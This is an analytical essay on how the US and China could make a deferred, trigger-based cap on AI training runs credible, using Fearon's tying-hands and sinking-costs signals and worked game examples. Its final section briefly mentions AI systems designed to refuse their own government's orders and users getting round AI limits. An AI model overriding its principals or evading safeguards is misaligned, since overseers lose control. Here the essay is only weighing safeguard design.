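# Tying hands and sinking costs to make deferred AI commitments credible

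## What a deferred AI commitment is and why it is doubted

A deferred commitment is a promise that a state makes now but that binds it only once a specified event, the trigger, occurs. In a deferred AI commitment, the trigger is a stage in the development of artificial intelligence. The relevant stage here is the automation of AI research, when AI systems do a specified share of the work of building the next AI systems (writing code, designing experiments and running them).

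Suppose the United States and China sign such an agreement today. Nothing changes in either country at first, but once AI does half of the research at the leading laboratories of either one, both must cap their training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models) at an agreed size. The two governments have signed no such agreement, and half is an arbitrary figure. For the agreement to be credible, China would have to believe today that some future American government, perhaps with a lead over everyone else, will slow its laboratories down because of an old agreement, and the United States would have to believe the same of China.

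The main reason to defer a cap on AI is that few states would accept one that began today. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a US publication on national security, argues that great powers will probably resist any constraint on AI while its military value is so uncertain and its progress so fast. Deferral avoids part of this resistance because neither side gives anything up at signing. Neither knows which of them will be ahead when the cap begins, so each can treat the agreement as insurance against the other's lead. However, the delay also makes the promise hard to believe.

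Here, a commitment is a state's promise about its own later conduct that others can plan around. It is credible when they have good reason to expect the state to keep it even when keeping it hurts. Credibility therefore depends on what others know and expect, so even a sincere government can lack it.

### Signing, trigger and performance

The dates that matter are signing, the trigger, and performance, when the state must hold its training runs under the cap. Each side's knowledge and options change from one date to the next.

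| Date | The state that promises | The state that must rely on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Knows its present intentions, but not who will lead later. Can still accept inspections or penalties at little cost. | Sees the words and whatever the other side pays to back them. Can demand safeguards or walk away. |
| Trigger | Knows before anyone else how far its own laboratories have automated their research. Can report this, delay or dispute it. | Depends heavily on that report. Can challenge it if the agreement gives a right to do so. |
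| Performance | Knows the size of its own training runs. Can comply, cheat in secret or break the cap openly. | Sees what inspectors, intelligence services and monitoring equipment reveal. Can punish the breach or try to match it. |

Safeguards are easiest to get at signing, while both governments are still unsure who will need them. By the time the commitment is triggered, one government may know it is ahead, which would give it much less reason to bargain.

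Years may pass between signing and the trigger, but performance may be due only weeks after the trigger. That short interval creates a separate problem, because a government that sees the trigger coming can start one very large training run before the cap begins, or keep its reported level of automation just under the threshold.

Figures from a single company show how easy the second trick could be. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has already met a trigger set at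 half of all code, but is only about halfway to one set at half of all research led by AI. An agreement that specified only "half of AI research" would let each government pick the measure that suited it, and each would need comparable, verifiable figures from the other's laboratories.

### Cheap to sign, dear to keep

V is the gain a state makes by breaking its promise. When the state signs, it can only guess at V, which depends on a future that may never come, and governments discount such guesses heavily.

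Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that the trigger will arrive while the agreement lasts, and values the gain from breaking the cap at 100 units. If it intends to comply, signing carries an expected loss of 50, because it has a one-in-two chance of having to forgo the 100. If it intends to cheat, it loses nothing by signing, gains some goodwill, and may lead a rival to relax. Others therefore learn little from a bare signature, because the government they have most reason to fear loses the least by signing.

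When the trigger is reached, the prize that states could only guess at when they signed becomes real, and it is quite possibly bigger than anyone expected. When AI systems do much of the research, each improvement can speed up the search for the next, so a lead of a few months, which rivals might once have closed, could widen. This tempts a state to break out, which means making a deliberate, sustained effort to do what it promised not to do and accepting the penalties, unlike a small violation that a government hopes to hide or explain away. Breakout time is the interval between the decision to break out and the point at which others can no longer stop or match it.

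Automation may shorten breakout time without shortening the time that others need to react. If a rival needs two months to notice a breach and four more to agree on a response and carry it out, a breakout time of twelve months leaves it six months to spare. If automated research makes the work three times as fast, breakout time falls to four months and the response comes two months late. Faster research does not by itself speed up inspection or diplomacy, though AI might help inspectors somewhat.

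How far V rises is open to dispute. If progress depends chiefly on chips and electricity, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for machines, and breakout time will shrink by less than the threefold speed-up suggests. V could even fall, because a government whose own laboratory has just built something its engineers cannot control has a selfish reason to stop, whatever it signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable autonomous AI agents among the threats that talks with China could cover, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But one government may have this fear and the other may not, so the agreement has to hold even when one of them thinks the danger slight and the prize enormous.

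### Insincere now, or tempted later

Other states can doubt a deferred promise on two quite different grounds.

One reason for doubt is that the promising state may never have meant to keep its promise. Scholars of signaling call a state's hidden disposition its type. Here a "restrained" type intends to keep the promise, while an "aggressive" type would break it when it would benefit from doing so. Each government knows its own type at signing, or thinks it does, but has to guess the other's. An act that only a restrained government would be willing to perform would help the other government judge its type.

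The second ground for doubt remains even when governments completely trust each other's present intentions. A government can be sincere on the day it signs and change its mind when V turns out to be far larger than it had supposed. More candour at signing does not help, because the government cannot disclose a temptation it has not yet felt. The same people will also not necessarily be in office. When President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, he told him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a promise that rests on the rapport between two men may lapse before its trigger arrives. The useful remedy for this second doubt is constraint, meaning an arrangement that penalises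 whoever then holds power for breaking the promise, or makes breaking it impossible.

A state can abandon a promise when circumstances change, as Russia did with the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures last revised in 2011. Participating states share information about their armed forces. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop. The measures were voluntary, which makes them relatively easy to abandon, according to War on the Rocks. Whatever Russia had intended when it accepted them, it stopped sharing the information during a war, when its neighbours had most use for it.

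A remedy for one doubt can leave the other unresolved. If China opened its largest data centres to American visitors next month, Washington would learn something about Beijing's present intentions, but the visits would not constrain what Beijing did three years later. A lock on the chips themselves would reveal little about anyone's sincerity, but as long as nobody could bypass it, it would restrain even a government that had lied at signing. The political scientist James Fearon distinguishes between two ways of backing a promise. Tying hands means accepting a penalty if the promise is broken, and sinking costs means taking a loss up front to show good faith.

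### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their talks are still far from a deferred commitment. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that both sides had agreed to that name, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But China's State Council uses only "AI" in its text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces beside the American one, and the state news agency Xinhua does the same in its report, *Urgent* (2026). An agreement with a trigger would require the two governments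 to agree on much more than the technology's name.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. According to a statement from China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they held a first session in September and planned to hold the next before the end of November. It is unclear whether that second session took place. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the incident channel and what kinds of notice each side would give.

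Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and neither would restrain AI development in either country. War on the Rocks therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The comparison seems right. A government could use such a channel to announce that a trigger had occurred, but the other side could not use it to check the announcement.

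Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the meeting, Bessent had expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release. The public results were more limited. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

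The US broadcaster VOA pointed out that no written statement following the talks includes that understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments still have to decide which operations count as major.

Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of their content, timing or how they would apply to the two countries. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. People who want an agreement may welcome such a quick change of mind, but it also shows that a president's position in one season is a poor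 guide to his position in the next.

Each side also has new reasons to distrust the other. The US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China is on track to meet its 2026 pledge to buy soybeans but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Training runs are harder to verify than soybean purchases because they leave no shipping records.

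*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, asks for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A government that promises a deferred cap needs such tools to keep its word, but building them does not oblige anyone to use them.

The two governments are slow to reach written agreements, even on narrower subjects. Their militaries have been working on a memorandum on accident prevention, which Beijing disclosed after the September visit, but officials in Washington still disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

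## Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) asked how a sincere leader can convince a rival when a bluffer would use the same words. He answered that the sincere leader has to attach a cost to the words, and he compared two ways of doing so.

Both signals are older than Fearon's article. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a state could make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands, which dates from the 1950s. The political scientist Kai Quek finds both signals in the work of the economist Michael Spence. In Spence's account, education can show an employer that a worker is able, and it takes the worker the same effort whatever happens afterwards. Spence also described sellers who make the terms of a sale depend on what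 the buyer later finds out about the product. A guarantee works like this, because it costs the seller money only if the product fails.

### The crisis game

Fearon's game has two players, a defender and a challenger. The defender has something the challenger wants, such as territory. The defender moves first and decides how large a signal to send, if any. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender must either fight or give way.

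The defender's type here is its resolve, meaning its willingness to fight if challenged. This is private information, which the challenger does not have.

A defender sinks costs when it pays for a signal upfront and cannot get the money back. In Fearon's definition, such signals "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". A defender ties its hands when it arranges to incur a cost only if it backs down after a challenge. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the audience cost, the political loss a leader suffers at home for going back on a public statement. His example of sinking costs is mobilizing troops, although he conceded that pure cases are rare.

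Fearon's game is about threats, which a leader breaks by doing nothing, whereas a deferred AI commitment is a promise of restraint, which a leader breaks by acting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reverses the game to fit such promises. Fearon's two definitions carry over more easily than his results do, since one can still ask whether the sender bears the cost in every case or only if it breaks its word.

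### Why nobody bluffs in equilibrium

Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either signal in equilibrium, when each side is doing the best it can given what the other side does. Leaders who tie their hands or sink costs in that equilibrium always respond when challenged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 5, 50 or 100 to the defender, with equal probability, and only the defender knows which. A war costs the defender 30 and gives it an even chance of keeping the territory, so fighting is worth half the territory's value, minus 30. Giving way is worth zero, so without any signal, only a defender that values the territory at 100 would fight. One challenger in five attacks whatever it sees, and the other four attack only if they expect the defender to give way.

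Suppose the defender sinks a cost of 10, which is enough to deter the four cautious challengers. A defender that values the territory at 50 now has a four-in-five chance of keeping it, worth 40, so it will pay the 10 even though it would give way to the fifth challenger. Once challengers work this out, they can no longer infer from a signal of 10 that a defender would fight. The most resolute defender has to spend more than 40 to stop the bluffer from copying it.

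Small penalties fail in the same way when the defender ties its hands. With a penalty of 10 for backing down, even the defender that values the territory at 5 would bluff, because it expects to gain 4 from scaring off cautious challengers and lose 2 in penalties. With a penalty of 25, the expected loss rises to 5, which exceeds the gain, so the defender would not bluff.

The table gives each defender's choice, and its expected payoff, once the signal is large enough to stop the bluffing.

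| Value of the territory | Value of fighting | Defender can sink a cost of 41 | Defender can set a penalty of 25 for backing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −27.5 | Sends nothing and gives way: 0 | Sends nothing and gives way: 0 |
| 50 | −5 | Sends nothing and gives way: 0 | Signals, and fights if attacked: 39 |
| 100 | 20 | Signals, and fights if attacked: 43 | Signals, and fights if attacked: 84 |

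A defender that fully intends to fight never expects to suffer the penalty for backing down, so a large penalty is no worse for it than a small one. Fearon therefore suspected that a half-hearted signal could do harm, because the challenger might infer that the defender lacks the resolve for a stronger one.

Real leaders do bluff. Fearon listed this among the puzzles his model leaves open, because the inference that defeats bluffing looks plausible but does not operate in every actual crisis. One likely reason is that the challenger in the game can see exactly how large the signal is, while a Chinese official could only estimate what an American president would suffer for abandoning an AI agreement in 2030.

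### Why tying hands pays better and causes more wars

Fearon's other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

In the example, the average defender gets 41 by tying its hands and about 14 by sinking costs. Part of the difference is waste, because the defender that values the territory at 100 has to spend 41 on its sunk-cost signal even when the signal deters an attack. That defender never incurs the tied-hands penalty, because it never backs down.

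The rest comes from the defender in the middle row. Without a penalty, it would give way rather than fight at a loss of 5. With a penalty of 25 for giving way, it prefers to fight, so its threat becomes genuine and the cautious challengers stay away. But one challenger in five attacks anyway, and this defender then fights a war that it would otherwise have avoided. In the example, the chance of war doubles from one in fifteen to two in fifteen. The size of the increase depends on the chosen numbers, but Fearon also found that tying hands makes war more likely.

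The middle defender is the most instructive of the three for a deferred AI commitment because it resembles a government that will waver when the trigger is met. A large enough penalty for breach can keep such a government to its promise, but money sunk at signing cannot.

The extra risk of war has a counterpart too. A government that has tied its hands may keep complying with the cap on training runs when it would be wiser to stop, for instance because it suspects its rival of cheating but cannot prove it. Negotiators could write exit clauses for such cases, but each one would make the promise easier to abandon.

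### Two more kinds of cost

Fearon's two signals differ in when the cost is due and whether it depends on what the sender does later. A sunk cost is due immediately, regardless of the sender's later actions, while a tied-hands cost is due later and depends on those actions. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified and named the other two combinations.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
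|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | **Sunk cost.** A state builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally. | **Reducible cost.** A state that threatens war builds bomb shelters, which repay part of their cost if war comes. |
| **Paid later** | **Installment cost.** The state has to guard, staff and maintain the base every year. | **Tied-hands cost.** A leader makes a public threat and loses support at home if he backs down. |

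The nuclear base shows why it helps to separate installment costs from sunk ones. Quek cites a total cost of $384 million for building the special facilities that hold American nuclear weapons at existing airbases abroad, and estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. The estimate is rough because he divides the projected US nuclear budget evenly among all operational warheads and assumes twenty per base. Even so, a rival judging the American commitment should count the upkeep as well as the construction.

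Unlike past payments, future ones can be stopped by the sender. Quek therefore distinguishes installment costs that a state cannot escape, perhaps because dismantling a base would cost more than running it, from those it can cancel. If the temptation to cancel is strong, the state also needs a way to tie its hands so that it keeps paying. An AI agreement could easily include cancellable costs. If a government promises to pay for ten years of foreign inspections, the later years add little to its credibility unless cancelling them would hurt the government.

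Reducible costs are like a deposit, in that the sender incurs them at the start and gets something back by doing what it said it would do. Quek describes several ways this can happen with a threat of war. A state that buys weapons early has already paid part of the cost of fighting. Shelters and evacuations reduce the losses from a war without making victory more likely. A government that lost support by raising taxes for defence may look far-sighted once the war starts.

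He finds examples in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received that report shortly before he proposed a settlement. He received it alongside news that US forces had gone on high alert and a journalist's leak that an invasion was close, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced his proposal.

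For a promise of restraint, the refund must work in reverse, so that the state recovers its money only if it holds back.

### How people read the signals

Quek tested all four costs in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read about a territorial dispute in which country X threatened war unless country Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each participant one kind of cost and one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly"). Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

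| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one. Average credibility fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. This is consistent with Fearon's suspicion about half-hearted signals. With reducible costs, however, credibility rose at the low cost and again at the high cost, and both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Quek tentatively suggests that people find it natural for X to want its money back, whether the sum is large or small.

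Quek concludes that every kind of cost can improve credibility when it is high. The evidence for installment costs is weaker than this suggests, because the gap between 0 and 10 could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Only the comparison between 2 and 10 reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.040). Participants apparently discounted future payments, so a long schedule of payments may not impress a rival.

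X bears no cost in any of the four conditions in the left-hand column, yet their averages run from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone must have shifted people's answers, so the higher average for tied hands (4.91, against 4.27 for sunk costs) is weak evidence that tying hands works better. The rise within each row is safer evidence. Reducible costs gained 1.84 points, against 0.85 for sunk costs, but they also started lowest and finished about level with tied hands.

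These participants judged a threat between imaginary countries and had nothing at stake. An earlier experiment by Quek, in 2016, used games with real incentives and gave less support to sunk costs as a signal. Players he assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs raised the decision-makers' estimates of a state's resolve, as they did for the public. But the decision-makers differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Those differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy and had little to do with military or political experience. A hawk and a dove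 in the same cabinet would therefore probably interpret the same intelligence report about Chinese data centres differently.

Two studies of the American public support the same conclusion, and they are more relevant to an AI agreement because they deal with conciliatory moves. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, used the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to study how people interpret costly signals. They argue that people welcome information that fits what they already believe and dismiss the rest, so a signal's cost depends partly on the observer. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative US sample, respondents believed that mobilizing a small part of an army signaled hostility, but not that withdrawing even a large part signaled goodwill. If governments react like those respondents, a state that wants to convince others of its restraint will need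 a much costlier signal than a state that wants to frighten them.

### Real acts often do both jobs

Fearon treated mobilization as an example of sinking costs. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilization also ties hands, because the troops make victory more likely and so give the state more reason to fight.

Slantchev builds this into a model in which both sides choose how far to mobilize. If striking first brings no advantage, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces mobilized. Suppose a state values a territory at 100 and would lose 30 in a war. If each side has mobilized 10 units, the state has an even chance of winning, and fighting is worth 20. If it raises its own force to 30 units while the other side stays at 10, its chance rises to three in four, and fighting is worth 45. These figures leave out the cost of the troops,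 which the state has paid whether or not it fights. Giving way is still worth nothing, so the state now forgoes 45 by backing down instead of 20.

In Slantchev's model, both states may mobilize enough to make themselves willing to fight but too little to make the other give up. War then breaks out even though neither is still mistaken about the other. Uncertainty led them to build up their forces, and those forces now make war worthwhile.

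In a footnote that Slantchev quotes, Fearon acknowledged that the chance of winning should grow with the size of a military signal. He defended separating the two mechanisms, arguing that one has to understand each alone before analysing a mixture. That seems fair, provided that nobody then treats a real policy as purely one or the other. An expensive act can have side effects that raise or lower the temptation to break a promise. Suppose a government spends heavily on computing capacity for safety tests to prove its good intentions. If it can later use the same machines to train models, the spending has made it easier to break out of its commitment.

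### Sorting AI policies

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four costs to AI and sorts policies as follows.

- Tying hands covers public commitments, such as policy statements, votes in international bodies and pledges to test AI models.
- Sunk costs include licensing and registration rules for algorithms, as well as large investments in facilities for testing and evaluation.
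- Under installment costs come continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs include investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret, and commitments to help develop standards.

CSET's general definition of a costly signal is a signal for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This fits tying hands but not sinking costs, because a state that has sunk a cost bears the same cost whether it backs down or not.

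Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires a licence for very large training runs, as evidence that the United States will respect a cap when the trigger arrives in 2030. To count as a sunk cost under Fearon's definition, the expense must fall on the sender immediately, be impossible to recover, and leave the sender's incentives to keep or break the promise unchanged.

In 2027 the government spends a small sum, by a state's standards, to draft the law and open an office. Companies bear most of the expense because they have to file applications and submit to checks every year, but the promise in doubt is the government's. The government does suffer some political damage if it annoys its largest technology firms. If Congress repeals the law in 2030, the remaining payments stop. Licensing is therefore mostly an installment cost that the government can cancel.

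The law might also tie a company's hands. If the cap is a condition of the licence, a company that exceeds it can lose its permission to operate. But the government that made the promise can waive this penalty. The law would tie the government's own hands only if repealing or ignoring it would hurt the government, for example because courts or voters would punish the attempt.

CSET's choice of interpretable models as a reducible cost has a different problem. In Quek's scheme, the sender recovers a reducible cost by keeping its promise. A government that pays for research into interpretable models may well earn the money back through more reliable systems, but it would benefit from those systems just as much after breaking the cap. The expense would work as a deposit only if someone else could withhold the benefit.

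## What the signaling model says about promises of restraint

A bluffer in Fearon's game wants to look more dangerous than it is, while a state that signs a deferred AI commitment in bad faith wants to look less dangerous, and this changes which signals work. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that peaceful intentions are systematically harder to signal than a willingness to fight.

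### The reversed game

Patell and Guest study an American promise not to use dominant AI to threaten other countries' survival. Dominance means a lead so large that the United States could get its way on everything and keep that lead. A rival that doubts the promise can start a preventive conflict, fighting now to stop the United States from becoming dominant.

The game has two players, a sender that makes the promise and a rival that decides whether to trust it. It runs in three steps.

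1. The sender learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which the rival can only estimate. It then chooses a signal with a cost of m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does, the game ends.
3. Otherwise, the sender acquires dominant AI and decides whether to exploit it.

An aggressive sender gains V by exploiting its dominance, while a restrained sender gains nothing. Conflict costs each side c. The rival loses more from exploitation than from conflict, so it would rather fight than trust a sender that is sure to betray it.

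A triggered cap on training runs is different, because a rival that refuses to sign may keep building AI without limits. Applying the game to such an agreement therefore requires adapting it, which Patell and Guest do not do. In the adapted version, "conflict" means the collapse of the agreement, and "exploitation" means breaking the cap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 60, that each side loses 10 if the deal collapses, and that the rival loses 100 if the sender signs and then breaks the cap. If both sides keep the agreement, each gets zero. Without a signal, the rival weighs a certain loss of 10 against the risk of losing 100, so it will sign only if it puts the chance of betrayal at 10 per cent or less. A signal matters only when the rival thinks betrayal is more likely than that.

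Even an aggressive sender would rather keep the agreement and get zero than see it collapse and lose 10. Both sides would therefore gain from a promise the rival could rely on. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this situation is general. Because fighting is costly, there is always some settlement that both sides prefer to war, but they may be unable to commit to it. Patell and Guest based their games on his model and Fearon's.

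### Why money up front does not help

Suppose the sender pays a sunk cost m before the rival decides. An aggressive sender that pays and wins the rival's trust gets 60 − m. If it does not pay and the agreement collapses, it gets −10, so it will pay up to 70, which is V + c. A restrained sender gains nothing from breaking the cap, so it gets −m if it pays and −10 if it does not. It will therefore pay at most 10.

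A signal separates the types if only the restrained sender sends it. In this game, no sunk cost can separate them. Both types would pay 8, only the aggressive type would pay 40, and neither would pay 80. An expensive gesture of goodwill could even count against the sender, because only a state that planned to break its promise would find it worth the cost.

In the territorial dispute, the sincere defender was willing to spend more than the bluffer because it valued the territory more. With a promise of restraint, however, an insincere sender has more to gain than a sincere one from winning the rival's trust.

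Installment costs fail for the same reason. If the sender agrees to pay for years of inspections whether or not it keeps the cap, an aggressive sender will accept a bill of up to 70, while a restrained one will accept only up to 10. The only difference is that the sender avoids any payments not yet due if the agreement collapses.

Patell and Guest see one indirect use for sunk costs. Voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government also wasted money on it, in which case the spending raises the penalty for breaking the promise.

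Yoder also notes that the most prominent gestures of reassurance often make the sender more vulnerable, so even a well-meaning state may hesitate to make them. If restrained states often make no such gesture, a rival cannot infer much about a state's intentions when it makes none.

### Why penalties and deposits can work

As with threats, a sincere sender can accept a very large tied-hands penalty because it never expects to pay it. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive sender would sign, break the cap and come out 20 ahead. With a penalty of 60 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the cap. (At exactly 60 it is indifferent, and Patell and Guest assume that it complies.)

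Both types then sign and comply. They pool, meaning they behave alike and the rival cannot tell them apart. The rival is safe with either type, so it does not need to distinguish them.

The aggressive sender benefits from the penalty too, because without it a wary rival would refuse to sign and the sender would lose 10. A government with doubtful intentions may therefore have good reason to ask for strict penalties against itself, so its willingness to accept them does not prove that its intentions are good.

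A refundable deposit of 60, which is a reducible cost, has the same effect. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, because the sender has already handed over the money and nobody has to be willing to punish it later. Their main example is escrow, in which a third party holds the assets. But the sender also loses its deposit if the rival starts a conflict, so in the example it would then lose 70 instead of 10.

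The table shows what the sender gets in each case.

| Kind of cost | Aggressive sender signs and breaks the cap | Either type signs and complies | Agreement collapses after the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 60 − m | −m | −10 − m | No amount separates the types |
| Installment | 60 − m | −m | −10 | No amount separates the types |
| Tied-hands | 60 − m | 0 | −10 | Both types comply if m is at least 60 |
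| Reducible | 60 − m | 0 | −10 − m | Both types comply if m is at least 60 |

### When tied hands do separate the types

Tied hands can separate the types if an aggressive sender finds it painful to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears the rival will catch up. Suppose an aggressive sender loses 15 by complying, a restrained sender loses nothing by complying, and the penalty for breach is 72. The aggressive sender now loses 12 if it signs and breaks the cap, 15 if it signs and complies, and 10 if the agreement collapses. It prefers collapse, so it does not sign. The restrained sender signs and gets zero.

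This happens only if the penalty is at least V + c, or 70, and the fear reduces the aggressive sender's payoff at least as much as collapse does. A deposit can separate the types under the same conditions. Sunk and installment costs still cannot, because the restrained sender will not accept costs above 10.

Yoder notes that models of reassurance have consistently produced a similar result, in which the greediest states pursue their aims at once instead of hiding them. The rival then knows what kind of state it faces, but the two sides reach no agreement, and in Patell and Guest's original version they go to war.

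Better information does not always help to keep the peace. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were still unsure what Hitler wanted. As Britain learned more about his aims, it became more certain that it was unwilling to satisfy them. With a cap on AI training, it is probably better for a state to comply while others doubt its intentions than for it to refuse to sign and leave others certain why.

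### A prize that outgrows the penalty

V may be much larger when the trigger arrives than it was at signing. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If V has risen from 60 to 180, a sender that breaks the cap still gains 120 after a penalty of 60.

The penalty may also shrink. A state with dominant AI might no longer care much about the governments that were supposed to punish it. If AI makes its economy grow very fast, a sum that looks enormous today could become trivial.

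The penalty has to cover the largest plausible gain from breaking the promise, not just the average. Suppose the gain, V, is equally likely to be 20 or 180. A penalty set at the average of 100 would fail half the time, when V is 180. Governments would have to agree to the larger penalty at signing, when it may look absurdly high.

Threats do not have this problem. As Yoder explains, a rising state becomes more willing to fight as it gains power, so its threats become more credible. But if it behaves well today, that may be only because others can still constrain it.

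### A government that changes its mind

Fearon's model and the games above assume that a state's type never changes. But a sincere government may later be replaced or tempted, a danger Patell and Guest call the "type-shift problem."

They add a probability p that a restrained sender turns aggressive before the last step. The rival expects to lose 100 × p if it trusts the sender and 10 if it does not, so it will trust the sender only if p is at most 0.1. If p is higher, they argue, the arrangement in which both types sign and comply can break down.

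This does not follow from the conditions they set for that arrangement. The arrangement works because the penalty is at least 60, which is enough to restrain a sender that was aggressive from the start. A sender that turns aggressive later would also gain 60 and face the same penalty, so it complies too. The rival would be safe even if it were certain that the sender would change.

The threshold matters only if the new government would gain more from breaking the cap than it would lose to the penalty. A government that would gain 90 and face a penalty of 60 would still be 30 better off, so the rival should refuse to sign if it thinks such a government has more than a 10 per cent chance of taking office. Patell and Guest's broader conclusion, that a penalty may no longer be large enough once one side becomes dominant, is sound if we add the assumption that the gain exceeds the penalty.

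The threshold also matters in the special case where tying hands separates the types. With a penalty of 72, a government that turned aggressive after signing would lose 12 by breaking the cap and 15 by complying, so it would break the cap. To stop it, the penalty would have to exceed 75.

Deferral makes this problem worse because it leaves more time for the government to change. Suppose that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that a government the penalty is too small to deter takes power, and that it then stays in power. The cumulative chance is 8.7 per cent after three years and 11.5 per cent after four, so a rival might accept a three-year delay but refuse a four-year one.

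A 10 per cent threshold is demanding by the standards of existing agreements. Members of military alliances break their commitments about 25 per cent of the time in war, according to a figure cited by Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*. The comparison is only rough because alliances commit states to fight, which is harder than holding back.

Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help a little, because regular contact gives the rival fresh evidence about whoever is in power. But the rival may learn of a change too late to do much about it.

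### Removing the option

A third route is foreclosure, which removes the sender's ability to break its promise. In the game, it deletes the branch on which the sender exploits its dominance. If the rival is sure that branch is gone, the promise is credible no matter how large V becomes or who takes office.

Patell and Guest suggest that a country could make a promise of restraint credible by building AI systems that lack the capabilities needed to overpower another country, or systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them, even when their own government asks. They also discuss "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's (1987) idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

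Such weapons would have to recognise an attack, but their owner could fake one to unlock them, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. Patell and Guest point out that a geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. A cap on training runs is more like the geographical limit than the ban on first strikes, because it depends on the amount of computation and does not require a machine to judge anyone's motives.

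Patell and Guest raise several objections to foreclosure.

- **Control:** Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse a request. Users often find ways round the limits.
- **Verification:** The rival must be confident about the systems it knows of and also that no secret ones exist. Checking the second point might require it to track large amounts of computing power across the sender's territory.
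- **Useful inventions:** A harmless-looking AI system could help to invent a technology that the sender then uses as a weapon without any further help from AI.
- **Succession:** AI systems help to build their successors, so a safeguard in one generation must carry over to the next.

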